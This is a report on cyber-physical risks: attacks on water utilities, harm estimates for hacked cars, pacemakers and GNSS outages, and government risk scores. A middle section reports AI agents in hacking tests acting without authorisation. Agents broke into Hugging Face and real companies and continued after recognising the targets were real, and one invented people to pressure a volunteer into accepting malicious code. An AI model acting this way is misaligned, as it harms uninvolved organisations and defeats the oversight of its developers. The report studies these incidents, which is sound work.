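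Stengle and Tucker (2026) report in *Iran-style hackers shut down a Minnesota town’s water plant* that water stored in a tower kept the town supplied after the plant shut down. A full tower can supply a town by gravity for some time, which gives staff a chance to restart the plant by hand, but a patient whose pacemaker stops has no such reserve.

The attacks extended beyond Minnesota. *Hackers Target Water Systems in at Least Seven States*, from the Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI, reports that attackers changed passwords and that some places lost water pressure or flooded. Officials found no evidence that the drinking water had become unsafe. Near Atlanta, Clayton County briefly told residents to boil their water, according to NPR's *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front in the Iran war?* (2026). The 30 systems in Minnesota were about one in 5,000 of the more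 than 150,000 water and wastewater systems in the United States.

US intelligence agencies judged that Iran was probably behind the cyberattacks on Minnesota water facilities, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. spy agencies suspect Iran launched cyberattack on Minnesota water facilities* (2026). ASIS International's *OT Experts Call For More Controls* says that the attackers targeted industrial controllers. US agencies had been warning since April that hackers affiliated with Iran were exploiting such controllers.

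Hackers linked to Iran were also blamed for an attack in July that shut down a British power plant for four days. The British government called the plant a "small-scale energy generator" and said the wider energy system was never at risk, according to The Irish Times' *Iran-linked hackers accused of cyberattack that shut down British power plant* (2026).

Markus Mueller of the security company Nozomi Networks had "medium confidence" that the same attackers were behind the US and British incidents. He told Sabin (2026, *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities*) that the type of plant and the devices involved were still unknown in late August.

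### Whether AI helped to stop them

Nobody seems to have publicly attributed any of these stoppages to AI. Sabin's article doesn't either, despite its headline. It links the attacks to AI because the AI-written scripts in the August warning targeted a type of device that had played a key role in the water attacks. This overlap in equipment makes a connection possible but doesn't show that anyone used those scripts in Minnesota or Britain.

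The lack of attribution to AI is consistent with the advisory, which describes preparation and doesn't claim that the scripts have stopped a plant. It is only weak evidence that the attackers didn't use AI. Investigators at a stopped water plant may find a changed password or an unusual command, but neither would show whether a person or a model wrote the script. We know what the models did in Monterrey because Gambit recovered the attacker's own material. Nothing similar seems to be public for the water attacks.

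But the attackers may not have needed AI. Experts told Sabin that AI saves attackers time and expertise without fundamentally changing how they break in, and suspected Iranian hackers had studied US controllers for years. In 2025 political hackers opened the floodgates of a Norwegian dam through controls exposed to the internet. People with modest skills can therefore attack a single small dam or water plant. AI is more likely to make a difference when attackers want to hit many plants at once, because each may have equipment they haven't seen before.

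Doc McConnell, a former CISA official, similarly says in *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats* (Alspach, 2026) that AI mainly lets attackers carry out ordinary attacks faster and in greater numbers. If he is right, we should eventually see more attacks with physical effects, even if no single one can be traced to AI.

### 57 attacks in 2025

There was no such increase in 2025. *2026 OT Cyber Threat Report* (Ginter, Hale and Walhof, 2026) counted 57 cyberattacks worldwide with physical consequences, down from 76 in 2024. If attacks were independent of each other, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in ten. *Number of cyber incidents with a physical impact down in 2025* (Peterson, 2026), an independent commentary, calls the number very small and largely unchanged since 2022.

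Ginter works for Waterfall Security Solutions, which published the count with the incident database ICS STRIVE. Waterfall sells hardware that protects industrial networks, and the report recommends such hardware. A fall of 25% doesn't help Waterfall sell it, which is a reason to trust the figure, but the forecast that attacks will increase again in 2026 and 2027 deserves more caution.

Criminals using ransomware probably carried out most of the 57 attacks. Many ransomware attacks stop production without touching a controller, for example by disabling a factory's ordering system. In the most expensive case, Jaguar Land Rover's British factories stopped for more than a month, at an estimated cost of $2.5 billion to the British economy. Ginter and colleagues don't mention any effect on cars already on the road.

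Attacks by governments and political hackers, who often want a physical effect, doubled to 14. One of the 14 was the navigation-signal jamming that Ginter and colleagues blame for the grounding of the MSC Antonia.

The count leaves out hospitals, attacks the researchers weren't confident about, and attacks that weren't public when it appeared. For example, during coordinated attacks on Poland's energy system on 29 December 2025, attackers affected a steam turbine at a plant that supplies heat to 50,000 people. CERT Polska (2026), the Polish team that handles such incidents, published its analysis in August, more than four months after the count appeared. The attackers had used a private mobile network, a route investigators hadn't seen before. Some carmakers use such networks to keep their connected cars off the public internet.

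A count of attacks also leaves out how many sites each attack reached, which matters more than the number of attacks for a common-cause failure. One of the 14 was a Ukrainian attack that disrupted drone programming at more than 400 Russian military sites, and it must have counted as a single attack. Counted the same way, the attack on 30 Minnesota water systems might add only one to the total for 2026.

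### Who might want to hurt people

Attackers' incentives, as well as the skill required, have kept these numbers low. In TechTarget's *OT attacks shift from recon to physical control, raising stakes*, Forrester analyst Paddy Harrington argues that organised criminals want money and usually have little interest in physical harm. Governments have to consider that their target may retaliate. Gartner analyst Katell Thielemann is more worried that AI will help people with other motives, who can now learn how industrial equipment works from public manuals.

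Few people want to kill strangers, and until now most of them have lacked the skill to attack machinery. If AI supplies that skill, the number of attackers could rise quickly even if nobody's motives change.

Cheap AI analysis could also make it worthwhile for attackers to study equipment that few people use. Victor Wieczorek of the security company GuidePoint told Alspach that attackers could now spend "$3 and three minutes with an LLM" on a system they would never attack again. He gave no measurements, and three minutes is surely too little time to analyse the secret radio protocol of a heart implant.

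Alspach's article, published in November 2026, still used the Monterrey attack from ten months earlier as its real-world example of AI in an industrial attack. Attackers may have used AI in the meantime without anyone finding out, but no case of AI causing physical damage was widely known by then.

### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

People intended all of those attacks. In July 2026, however, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, without anyone at OpenAI asking them to. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company had given the agents difficult hacking exercises, and some of them went looking for the answers on other companies' computers. Of the 898 exercises, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the exercises that agents discussed with each other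 during the incident.

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, found that about 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face over six days and about 1,200 exchanged messages and files, according to Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also broke into OpenAI's own systems and read 956 stored secrets, such as login credentials. OpenAI says its customers' data was unaffected.

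Much of the attack on Hugging Face did not even help the agents cheat, because most of them already had the answer that the test required. They kept attacking because they wrongly believed that the test would also check how they had found it. Some agents noted in their written reasoning that they were probably acting without authorisation. When one of them paused because of this, another posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline.

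On 4 July, before the attack on Hugging Face, heavy activity by the agents caused an outage of a software service inside OpenAI. There is no sign that it was deliberate. The outage is at least as relevant to physical systems as the attack, because a server that supports robotaxis or a hospital laboratory could fail in the same way, even if the agent had no information about what the server was for.

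### The three organisations in Anthropic's review

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations. The models' task was to find hidden text on a simulated network. Anthropic had incorrectly told them they had no internet access, so they initially treated the real computers they found as part of the exercise.

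| Model | What it reached | What it did when there were signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | One company's login credentials and several hundred rows of a live database | Recognised in all four runs that the system was real, but continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 15 computers that ran its malicious software, then more systems at a security company | Decided that it was still in a simulation |
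| Internal research model | One company's internet-facing application, after scanning about 9,000 targets | Concluded that the target was real and stopped |

Anthropic says that none of the models was pursuing a goal of its own, and regards the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. Anthropic trained the models, so it has an interest in this interpretation. The interpretation fits the research model's behaviour fairly well, but it fits Opus 4.7 less well, because that model continued after recognising that its target was real. In two of its four runs, Opus 4.7 reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. The newest model behaved best, but Anthropic warns against drawing firm conclusions from three incidents that weren't a controlled comparison.

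The Mythos 5 case shows how an agent can reach organisations it did not choose as targets. The model put malicious software in a public library that programmers use, where it remained for about an hour. Any company whose computers installed it in that time could have become a victim. Carmakers and makers of medical devices also use public software, so an agent could get into one of them the same way.

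The two victims that Anthropic reached hadn't noticed the intrusions. Other companies may have been broken into in similar ways without knowing it, so a lack of complaints is weak evidence that there were no more cases.

### The UK institute's 19 unsanctioned actions

AISI had an incident of its own in late July, when agents in a hacking exercise took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. AISI ran the exercise 122 times with several models, and the actions occurred in 10 of those runs. AISI's *Incident Report* attributes 17 of the actions to Mythos 5 and two to GPT-5.6 Sol.

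In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. It invented several people and used them to press a real volunteer to accept the code, but the volunteer refused. The agent also sent other people messages and files to persuade them, or their AI coding tools, to run harmful code.

The agents did this to solve the exercise, and nobody had told them to deceive anyone. Mistakes in the instructions made some agents think the exercise could not be solved within its rules, but others broke the rules even with correct instructions. AISI found no resulting harm, but it says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented the actions from succeeding.

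AISI found unsanctioned actions in about 8% of its runs, while Anthropic found break-ins in about one in 23,500. These rates can't be compared directly because AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access, ran a single difficult exercise and counted failed attempts as well as successes. Neither rate applies to the public's use of AI, because the models ran without the safeguards that normally block hacking. AISI knows of no clear sign of similar behaviour outside tests.

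Other developers and testers had similar incidents. OpenAI models exploited a real website during a test by Irregular on 29 July, according to CyberScoop's *AISI, OpenAI report more ‘unsanctioned’ model hacks*. Axios reported that Meta also said its models had hacked real systems during testing.

### How far these agents were from physical harm

These agents got into real computers without authorisation, but none is known to have injured anyone or reached an implant, a vehicle or a navigation system. They mostly took things that seemed useful for their tests, such as answers and passwords. Hugging Face stores datasets for AI tests, so it was a much more obvious place to look for these than a pacemaker, which contains neither.

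This is less reassuring about the companies that make and run those systems. A carmaker's servers also hold passwords and provide computing power, and an agent that took over 41 of them might find a way into the update system. An agent that was only trying to find an answer would have no reason to change how cars brake. It might still delete a file, overload a server or lock out staff, so an outage would be more likely than a car crash. The danger of an outage depends on what relies on the server, as with the robotaxis in Wuhan.

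The open-source case could have led to a different kind of accident. If the volunteer had accepted the code, other companies might have built it into their products. A carmaker that did so could then have sent it to its cars in a properly signed update. But the agent had designed the code to win a hacking exercise, so it would have made a car dangerous only if it had accidentally interfered with the driving software and the carmaker's tests had missed the problem.

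Agents may also be given more access to machines. Anthropic is previewing a standard that lets AI agents operate physical devices, starting with research laboratories and advanced manufacturers. The standard is meant to make this safe, but an agent with permission to move a machine could hurt someone without breaking into any system.

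## Calculations of how far the harm could spread

No attack, malfunction or AI agent is known to have disabled every implant, car or satellite receiver of one kind at once. To estimate how many people such a failure could hurt, researchers multiply measured numbers by guesses, and a single bad guess can make the estimate wrong by a factor of ten or more.

### A fleet that fails all at once

Waymo's November recalls each covered 4,488 cars. Suppose each car has a 1-in-1,000 chance of stalling in a given hour, a rate invented for illustration, and that the cars stall independently. On average, about 4.5 cars would stall each hour, and the chance of 100 stalling in the same hour would be less than one in 10^90.

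Adding a shared fault that stops every car at the same time, once in 10,000 hours (about 14 months of continuous running), raises the average only to about 4.9 cars an hour. Someone who tracked only the average could easily miss the change.

In safety engineering, the beta factor is the share of a unit's failures that come from a cause common to all the units. In this example it is one in eleven, or about 9%. The other ten in every eleven stalls are ordinary ones that a tow truck can deal with, so practically all the risk of a mass stoppage comes from the common cause.

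It would also take the company a long time to find out whether it had such a fault. Even with the fault, there is a 42% chance that a year would pass without a mass stoppage. To be 95% confident that such faults occur less than once in 10,000 hours, the company would need about 30,000 hours without one, or nearly three and a half years. Adding cars wouldn't shorten the wait, because they all go through the same hours. An update could introduce a new shared fault, and then the count would have to start again.

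One remedy is to divide the fleet into groups that run different software. With ten groups of about 449 cars, each with its own shared fault at the same rate, the average would still be 4.9. One of the groups would stop about every six weeks, but all ten would almost never stop together. This would probably be better for a city that can cope with a few hundred stalled cars. However, testing ten versions would be expensive, and all ten might still depend on the same servers or mobile network.

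### Stalled cars in Manhattan

In *Cyberphysical Risks of Hacked Internet-Connected Vehicles* (2019), Vivek, Yanni and colleagues calculated how many cars hackers would have to stall to bring Manhattan to a standstill. They used percolation theory, a branch of physics that covers questions such as how many pores in a rock can close before water stops getting through. In their model, a street closes when stalled cars block all its lanes, and the city comes to a standstill when too few streets remain open for traffic to cross it.

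They found that stalling 20% of all cars at rush hour would break the island into small areas with no way to drive between them. Stalling 10% would slow traffic so much that emergency vehicles couldn't get through quickly.

A simplified calculation shows why doubling the number of stalled cars much more than doubles the damage. On a packed three-lane street 50 cars long, if 10% of the cars stall at random, the chance that three stalled cars end up side by side somewhere is about 5%. If 20% stall, the chance is about 33%.

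Vivek and colleagues assumed that the cars would stop at random places and stay there. This makes their estimate too pessimistic, at least after the first hour or so, because many drivers would manage to steer a failing car to the kerb and people could push other cars out of the way. But the model left out panic and the queues that would spread across the bridges into neighbouring areas, which would make things worse.

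Stalling 20% of the cars also looks difficult. The largest carmaker in the United States sells about one new car in six, and many of its older cars have no internet connection, so an attacker would probably have to break into several makers or a supplier they share. An attack on a single maker could more plausibly stall the 10% that would hold up ambulances. The researchers advised dividing connected cars among many separate networks so that no single break-in reaches enough of them, which is the same remedy as dividing a fleet.

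The study was about traffic and didn't estimate deaths. The best evidence on deaths comes from marathons, which also close roads. *Delays in Emergency Care and Mortality during Major U.S. Marathons* (Jena, Mann and colleagues, 2017) looked at older patients hospitalized with a heart attack or cardiac arrest. On marathon days, 28.2% died within 30 days, compared with 24.9% on other days, and ambulance journeys took 4.4 minutes longer.

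That is 3.3 extra deaths per 100 patients, or about 50 for every 1,500 patients. The United States has roughly 2,200 heart attacks a day, about ten of them among Manhattan residents. Delays like those on a marathon day would therefore kill about one extra heart patient in Manhattan every three days. Gridlock could delay ambulances for much longer, and people have other emergencies too, but even an effect ten times as large would kill only three or four people a day. The same marathon-day delays across the whole country would kill about 70 heart patients a day.

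### The estimate of 3,000 deaths from a car hack

Consumer Watchdog, a Californian campaign group, made a far more alarming estimate in *Kill Switch* (2019): a hack of a whole fleet of connected cars at rush hour could kill about 3,000 people, roughly as many as died in the attacks of 11 September 2001. The group drew on unnamed people in the car industry and wanted carmakers to fit a switch that would let drivers disconnect their cars from the internet.

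In 2019 American police recorded about 6.75 million crashes, and about 36,000 people died on the roads, or one death for every 187 crashes. At that rate, the 3,000 deaths in the estimate would take about 560,000 crashes. A hacker who made cars speed up might cause deadlier crashes than usual, but rush-hour traffic is often slow, which makes crashes less deadly.

| Deaths | Crashes needed at the average US death rate |
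|---|---|
| 50 | About 9,400 |
| 750 | About 140,000 |
| 3,000 | About 560,000 |

Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles after the Jeep hack. If 10% of them were on the road at rush hour and all 140,000 crashed, about 750 people would die. To kill 50 people, an attacker would have to crash about one in 15 of those 140,000.

So 3,000 deaths would require an attack that reached several times as many cars as that recall covered and made most of the moving ones crash. Nobody has demonstrated an attack close to this. Valasek and Miller could disable the Jeep's brakes only at low speed, and the later flaws at Kia and Subaru gave no control over driving. A malicious over-the-air update might get past those limits, so the estimate isn't absurd. But it describes what could happen after a perfect attack without indicating how likely one is, and the group that produced it was campaigning for a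 remedy.

The 50-death threshold is much easier to reach than the group's estimate. Reaching 50 deaths would take a flaw that works at motorway speed on one popular family of cars, and an attacker willing to use it.

### What would have to go wrong with implants

For implants, the calculation has three terms:

deaths = devices reached × share altered × share of patients who die before help arrives

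The last term depends mostly on how many patients need constant pacing. Many people have a pacemaker because their heart sometimes pauses, and they would feel faint or notice nothing if the device stopped for an hour. Others have almost no heartbeat of their own. Published estimates of the share who need constant pacing range from a few per cent to about a third, because some doctors count only patients whose heart stops without pacing, while others include anyone whose own heartbeat is very slow.

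If 20% of patients are dependent and half of those die before help arrives, the last term is 10%. In the table, the numbers of St. Jude monitors and Abbott pacemakers are real, and all the other numbers are invented.

| Case | Devices reached | Share altered | Share who die before help arrives | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio attack on one random patient | 1 | 100% | 10% | 0.1 |
| Tampered programmer in one clinic | 300 | 100% | 1%, because clinicians are present | 3 |
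| Takeover of every St. Jude home monitor in 2016 | 260,000 | 10% | 10% | 2,600 |
| Harmful update to every recalled Abbott pacemaker in the US at once | 465,000 | 100% | 10% | 46,500 |
| The same update, stopped after 1% of patients | 4,650 | 100% | 10% | 465 |

In the laboratory attacks the first term stays small, because an attacker with a radio has to stand near each patient. (An attacker who picks one patient known to be dependent has a much better chance of killing than the average in the first row.)

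A compromised update system would change all three terms. It could reach every patient with the same model, and the implants would accept a properly signed update without any other exploit. Help would also take longer to arrive because so many patients could collapse at once. Americans have about 1,000 cardiac arrests outside hospital on an ordinary day. If 20% of 465,000 patients collapsed within an hour, there would be 93,000 cases, and ambulance services couldn't respond to even a tenth of them in time.

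The result is very sensitive to the dependent share. If the share is 2% instead of 20%, the fourth case leads to about 4,700 deaths, and if it is a third, about 78,000. All of these estimates are in the thousands or higher, so uncertainty about this share matters less than whether anyone could send such an update.

No published work demonstrates an attack on many pacemakers at once. The flaw in St. Jude's home monitors comes closest, but nobody showed an attack on all the monitors together, and clinics had to install Abbott's 2017 pacemaker firmware in person.

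The last row shows that a faulty remote update could still kill hundreds of patients even if the manufacturer stopped after sending it to 1% of them. To keep deaths below 50 under these assumptions, the first group would have to be smaller than 500 patients. The fault would also have to appear before the company updated the next group, so a gap of a few hours wouldn't be enough.

### Four estimates of the cost of losing GNSS

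Economists have studied GNSS outages much more thoroughly than hacked cars or implants. The most quoted figure is from *Economic Benefits of the Global Positioning System (GPS)* (O'Connor, Gallaher and colleagues, 2019), a study by the research institute RTI International for the US government's standards agency. O'Connor and colleagues interviewed nearly 200 experts and concluded that losing GPS would cost the United States about $1 billion a day, or up to 50% more during a long outage in April and May, when farmers are planting. Over 30 days, the loss could total $35 billion, or $45 billion in planting season, as C4ISRNET (2019) reported.

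Two British studies estimated a similar daily cost for a much smaller economy. London Economics' *Economic impact to the UK of a disruption to GNSS* (2017) put the loss from a five-day outage at £5.2 billion. The firm's update, *The economic impact on the UK of a disruption to GNSS* (Flytkjær and Sabri, 2023), written in 2021, estimated £7.6 billion for seven days.

Economists at the Brattle Group, a consulting firm, made the fourth estimate in a report for NextNav (2024). NextNav wants permission to run a backup to GPS on American radio frequencies, so it benefits if outages look expensive.

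| Source | Country | Length of outage | Estimated loss | Loss per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O’Connor and colleagues | US | 30 days | About $30 billion | $1 billion |
| NextNav | US | 1 day | $1.6 billion | $1.6 billion |
| NextNav | US | 7 days | $12.2 billion | $1.7 billion |
| NextNav | US | 30 days | $58.2 billion | $1.9 billion |
| London Economics | UK | 5 days | £5.2 billion | £1.0 billion |
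| Flytkjær and Sabri | UK | 1 day | £1.4 billion | £1.4 billion |
| Flytkjær and Sabri | UK | 7 days | £7.6 billion | £1.1 billion |

These four estimates are not really independent, because Brattle's economists mostly took RTI's figures and multiplied them by 1.29 for inflation. That adjustment turns RTI's planting-season total of $45 billion into $58 billion, almost exactly Brattle's 30-day figure. Farming accounts for $19.5 billion of Brattle's figure, but its economists say the effect on farms is negligible outside planting season. For most of the year, their method would therefore give about $39 billion.

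Their one-day figure is even weaker, because they divided the 30-day loss by 30 for every industry except telecommunications. This gives a loss of $650 million for farmers who lose GPS for one day, although most of them could plant the next day. Without farming, the one-day total is about $920 million.

The British and American estimates differ mostly because the economists counted different things. London Economics says that industries directly supported by GNSS produced £206 billion a year, or 11.3% of the British economy, so the whole economy produced about £5 billion a day. The estimated loss of £5.2 billion is therefore about a fifth of output during the outage, compared with less than 2% in the US study. But only £1.7 billion of that is lost output. The rest is mainly the value London Economics put on things such as time wasted in traffic and slower emergency services. Lost output alone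 is about 7% of what the British economy would have produced during the outage.

The British and American totals also differ in their main items. Emergency services, road transport and shipping make up almost 88% of the £7.6 billion, while Brattle's largest item for a 30-day outage is farming. In Britain, automatic cranes in ports would stop, and factories that keep little stock would soon run short of parts.

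Most of the increase between the two British studies, about £2.1 billion, comes from extending the outage by two days. Another £0.4 billion comes from putting a higher value on the same kinds of loss. Greater use of GNSS by 2021 added about £1.2 billion to the estimate, but better backup clocks and other improvements reduced it by about the same amount.

### Why the true cost could be higher

Dana Goward, president of the RNT Foundation (RNTF), thinks the American figure is far too low. In RNTF's *The billon-dollar-a-day GPS mistake?*, he points out that the US economy produces more than $60 billion a day, so a loss of $1 billion would be less than 1.7% of daily output. "That just doesn't seem right," he writes. This is only his intuition, but O'Connor and colleagues also call their total an underestimate. They included only shipping and industries that need the precision of GPS, and left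 out others that use it because it is free and convenient.

Even within those industries, they left out some losses. For companies that use GPS to manage vehicle fleets, they estimated a 30-day loss of $2.7 billion to $5.5 billion. This is one month of the labour, fuel and repair savings that GPS provides, minus a little because some good driving habits would continue without it. They didn't count losses from companies that would have to stop working because their whole business depends on GPS data, or the further disruption if the mobile network also failed.

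RNTF raises the related objection that the study measured the benefits of GPS against an imaginary world in which older systems had stayed in use and improved. The most important of these was Loran, a network of ground-based radio transmitters that the United States switched off in 2010. London Economics likewise says that losing GNSS unexpectedly is much worse than never having had it. A port that never had GPS would have kept its old equipment and staff who knew how to use it.

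Parolini (2026), in *The Hidden Load-Bearer*, suggests a much higher figure of $10 billion to $20 billion a day for the United States. He starts from the Texas power failure of February 2021, which he says cost $195 billion in a week, and adjusts for the number of industries that use GPS.

This comparison is poor. In Texas, people lost electricity and heating in freezing weather, and pipes burst in their homes. Without GPS, the lights and heating would probably stay on, because grid operators have other ways to monitor the power grid. Parolini also expects stock exchanges to suspend trading, whereas both RTI and London Economics found that exchanges have clocks good enough to continue. His figures are also inconsistent. His table lists a worldwide loss of $4 billion to $6 billion for one day, which is less than his daily figure for the United States alone.

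### Why the true cost could be lower

People would also adapt. *Analyzing the Importance of the Global Positioning System Throughout the U.S. Economy*, an article by RTI International, the institute behind the US study, says the damage would depend partly on how quickly industries could return to older technology. Delivery drivers would learn their routes again, and ports could bring in extra staff. In the British estimates, the first day of a week-long outage costs £1.4 billion and the other six cost about £1.0 billion each on average, as we would expect if people adapted.

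When GPS fails, a smartphone can automatically estimate its position from Wi-Fi hotspots and mobile masts. Flytkjær and Sabri's estimate of the harm to road navigation is 16% lower than the 2017 estimate, even though it assumes a longer outage, because more drivers had switched to smartphones.

But mobile networks could have more trouble as an outage goes on, because their backup clocks slowly drift. Brattle's economists, again relying on RTI's interviews, expect the networks to have little trouble in the first 48 hours and then decline rapidly. They estimate that 30 days without GPS would cost the telecommunications industry about 260 times as much as one day. The daily cost could therefore rise for phone companies while it falls for drivers. Doma, Bor and Oughton (2025), in *Assessing the Economic Impacts of Disruption to Global Positioning System (GPS) Services*, still describe the cost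 of outages of different lengths as a significant gap in knowledge.

The most important assumption is that whatever causes the outage disables all four global satellite navigation systems. O'Connor and colleagues assumed that the Russian, European and Chinese systems would fail together with GPS, and the British studies also cover GNSS as a whole. Many modern receivers can use several systems, so losing only GPS would cost much less. An attacker who broke into GPS ground control, with or without AI, would still have to break into three other control systems run by rival governments. A severe solar storm or a war between major powers could affect all four systems at once, but each would also do a lot of other damage.

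Brattle's economists considered only solar storms, and their probabilities are hard to believe. They put the yearly chance of a one-day nationwide outage at 28%, a seven-day outage at 4% and a 30-day outage at 0.7%. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025), a business lobby, has questioned these numbers, and GPS's record supports its doubts. GPS became fully operational in 1995, and if the 28% were right, the chance of no one-day outage in the next 29 years would be about one in 14,000. Yet Parolini, who wants people to take the risk more seriously, says there hasn't been a major outage in three decades.

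In May 2024 the strongest solar storm in about 20 years disrupted the high-precision guidance on American tractors during planting, but ordinary GPS kept working. It therefore seems to be a mistake to treat every severe solar storm as a GPS outage.

Local interference is much more likely than a national outage, and it costs less. Flytkjær and Sabri looked at jamming around the port of Dover, which handles £334 million of goods a day. They estimated that a 24-hour disruption could cost the economy up to that amount and leave more than 850 lorries in a queue over 10 kilometres long. Even this cost is probably too high, because most goods that arrive a day late are still worth nearly as much.

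### What a backup on the ground would change

The best-known backup is eLoran, a modern version of Loran that sends low-frequency signals from tall masts on the ground. These signals are much harder to jam than signals from space because they are far stronger. A receiver can typically find its position to within about 20 metres and the time to within a microsecond, which is accurate enough for a ship approaching a harbour and for most mobile phone masts. It isn't accurate enough for the automatic cranes that stack containers, as London Economics points out, although ports could at least schedule ships and stay open.

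London Economics put the cost of three British eLoran masts at about £50 million over 15 years. If eLoran prevented a fifth of the £5.2 billion loss from a five-day outage, it would pay for itself as long as the chance of one such outage in those 15 years was above about 5%. This leaves out the cost of new receivers, which could be considerable, and drivers wouldn't benefit if their phones couldn't pick up the signal.

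NextNav's proposed system would use 5G mobile masts. The company's economists calculate that it would prevent about 40% of the losses from a one-day GPS outage and 55% of those from a 30-day outage. It would not help people in remote areas without 5G coverage.

Users who need only the time have simpler options, such as buying better clocks or getting the time through an optical fibre, which a radio jammer can't affect. The banks show that this works, because neither RTI nor London Economics expects them to lose much in an outage.

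A backup helps most when it doesn't share a weakness with GPS. If GPS and its backup each had a one-in-100 chance of failing in a given year, and they failed independently, the chance that both would fail in the same year would be one in 10,000. But a backup that runs on mobile masts would fail with them in a long power cut, and if the masts relied on GPS for timing, it would also fail when GPS did. China and Russia already have ground-based backups, according to Parolini, while American efforts to build one have stalled.

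### Lives lost without GNSS

Most of these losses are financial, and delays to cargo rarely cause deaths. The exception is emergency services, which account for £3.5 billion of Flytkjær and Sabri's £7.6 billion estimate. Without GNSS, call handlers would take longer to find callers, and crews would take longer to reach them.

That £3.5 billion includes the cost of extra staff, so it can't be converted directly into deaths, but it does set an upper limit on them. The British government values preventing a death at roughly £2 million, so even if the whole sum represented lost lives, it would mean about 1,800 deaths in a week. The real number in the study's scenario must be lower, and probably much lower.

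NextNav quotes a finding by the US communications regulator that better location data could be worth $97 billion a year if it cut emergency response times by one minute. The regulator valued each life at about $9.6 million, so this equals roughly 10,000 lives saved a year, or 28 a day. An outage that made every response one minute slower would therefore kill more than 50 people in two days and about 830 in 30 days. A delay of two and a half minutes would kill about 2,000 over the same 30 days, if deaths rise in proportion to the delay.

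This calculation could easily be several times too high or too low, because the regulator extrapolated from limited local data to the whole country. Still, the marathon study, which used completely different evidence, points to a similar scale. The extra deaths it found among heart patients work out to about 16 a day nationwide for each minute of delay.

Response times probably wouldn't stay two minutes slower for a month, because ambulance crews know their own areas and callers can usually give an address. The greater danger is that the mobile network would get so bad after the first few days that some people couldn't call at all. A month without any GNSS could therefore kill thousands of people in the United States while costing well under $100 billion. In that case, planners who looked only at the economic estimates would miss the more serious harm.

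### The scenarios against the two lower thresholds

The table uses only the numerical parts of the California and OpenAI thresholds and ignores their conditions on what caused the harm.

| Scenario | Calculated harm | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion? | Thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 4,488 Waymo cars stop at once | Blocked streets in several cities | Probably not | No |
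| Hackers stall 20% of Manhattan's cars at rush hour | Gridlock, with perhaps a few deaths a day | Probably not in one day | No |
| Hackers crash a whole fleet of connected cars | 3,000 deaths, according to Consumer Watchdog | Yes, with about 9,400 average crashes | Yes, but only with hundreds of thousands of crashes |
| Radio attacks on implants | One or a few deaths | No | No |
| Harmful update to 465,000 pacemakers at once | About 4,700 to 78,000 deaths | Yes | Yes, but nobody has shown that it is possible |
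| The same update, stopped after 400 patients | About 40 deaths | No | No |
| Jamming at Dover for a day | Up to £334 million | No | No |
| No GNSS in the US for one day | $0.9 billion to $1.6 billion | Borderline | No |
| No GNSS in the UK for seven days | £7.6 billion | Yes | No |
| No GNSS in the US for 30 days | $30 billion to $58 billion, and about 830 deaths for each minute of delay | Yes | Possibly in deaths; in money only on Parolini's figures |

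## Forecasts and expert judgement beside pandemics, nuclear war and loss of control over AI

No published survey of experts seems to cover how likely AI is to cause a disaster through pacemakers, vehicles or GPS. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the survey of 272 experts, covered mass harm from dangerous AI capabilities in general. To compare such failures with pandemics or nuclear war, we have to use estimates of related risks, such as the British government's scores for national emergencies and forecasts of events that would kill hundreds of millions of people.

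### The British government's risk scores

The Cabinet Office's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), published on 14 July, sets out the British government's current view of the most serious emergencies. For each risk, officials describe a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst version they find plausible after discarding highly unlikely ones, and score its likelihood and impact, each from 1 to 5.

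The likelihood score covers five years for accidents and natural hazards but only two years for attacks, because attackers' plans can change quickly. The same score therefore means a higher yearly chance for an attack. For example, a score of 5–25% means about a 1–6% chance a year for an accident or natural hazard and about 2.5–13% for an attack.

The impact score depends on the most severe of seven kinds of consequence, including deaths, economic damage and disruption to essential services. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* lists a "moderate" impact, the middle score, as up to 200 deaths, up to 400 casualties or a cost of hundreds of millions of pounds. On the government's 2023 scale, "significant" means up to 1,000 deaths or a cost in the billions, and anything worse is "catastrophic".

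The chart of risk scores in the Cabinet Office's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) identifies risks only by number, and the loss of satellite positioning and timing is almost certainly number 23. Elsewhere in the guide, accidental disruption of space-based services is number 22 and a national power outage is 25a. In the Cabinet Office's *National Risk Register* (2025), the only risks between those two are the loss of satellite positioning and timing and the loss of all phone and data communications, in that order.

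| Risk | Impact | Likelihood | Period | Equivalent chance per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic | Catastrophic | 5–25% | 5 years | 1.0–5.6% |
| Loss of satellite positioning and timing | Significant | 0.2–1% | 5 years | 0.04–0.2% |
| Severe space weather | Significant | 5–25% | 5 years | 1.0–5.6% |
| Deliberate disruption of UK space systems | Significant | 5–25% | 2 years | 2.5–13.4% |
| Cyberattack on water or data infrastructure | Moderate | 5–25% | 2 years | 2.5–13.4% |
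| Nuclear miscalculation not involving the UK or its allies | Significant | 1–5% | 2 or 5 years | 0.2–2.5% |

Officials think a severe solar storm is at least five times as likely as a complete loss of satellite navigation, so they evidently don't expect every such storm to cause one. The National Audit Office says a severe storm could disrupt satellite navigation and timing, but disruption can be brief or partial.

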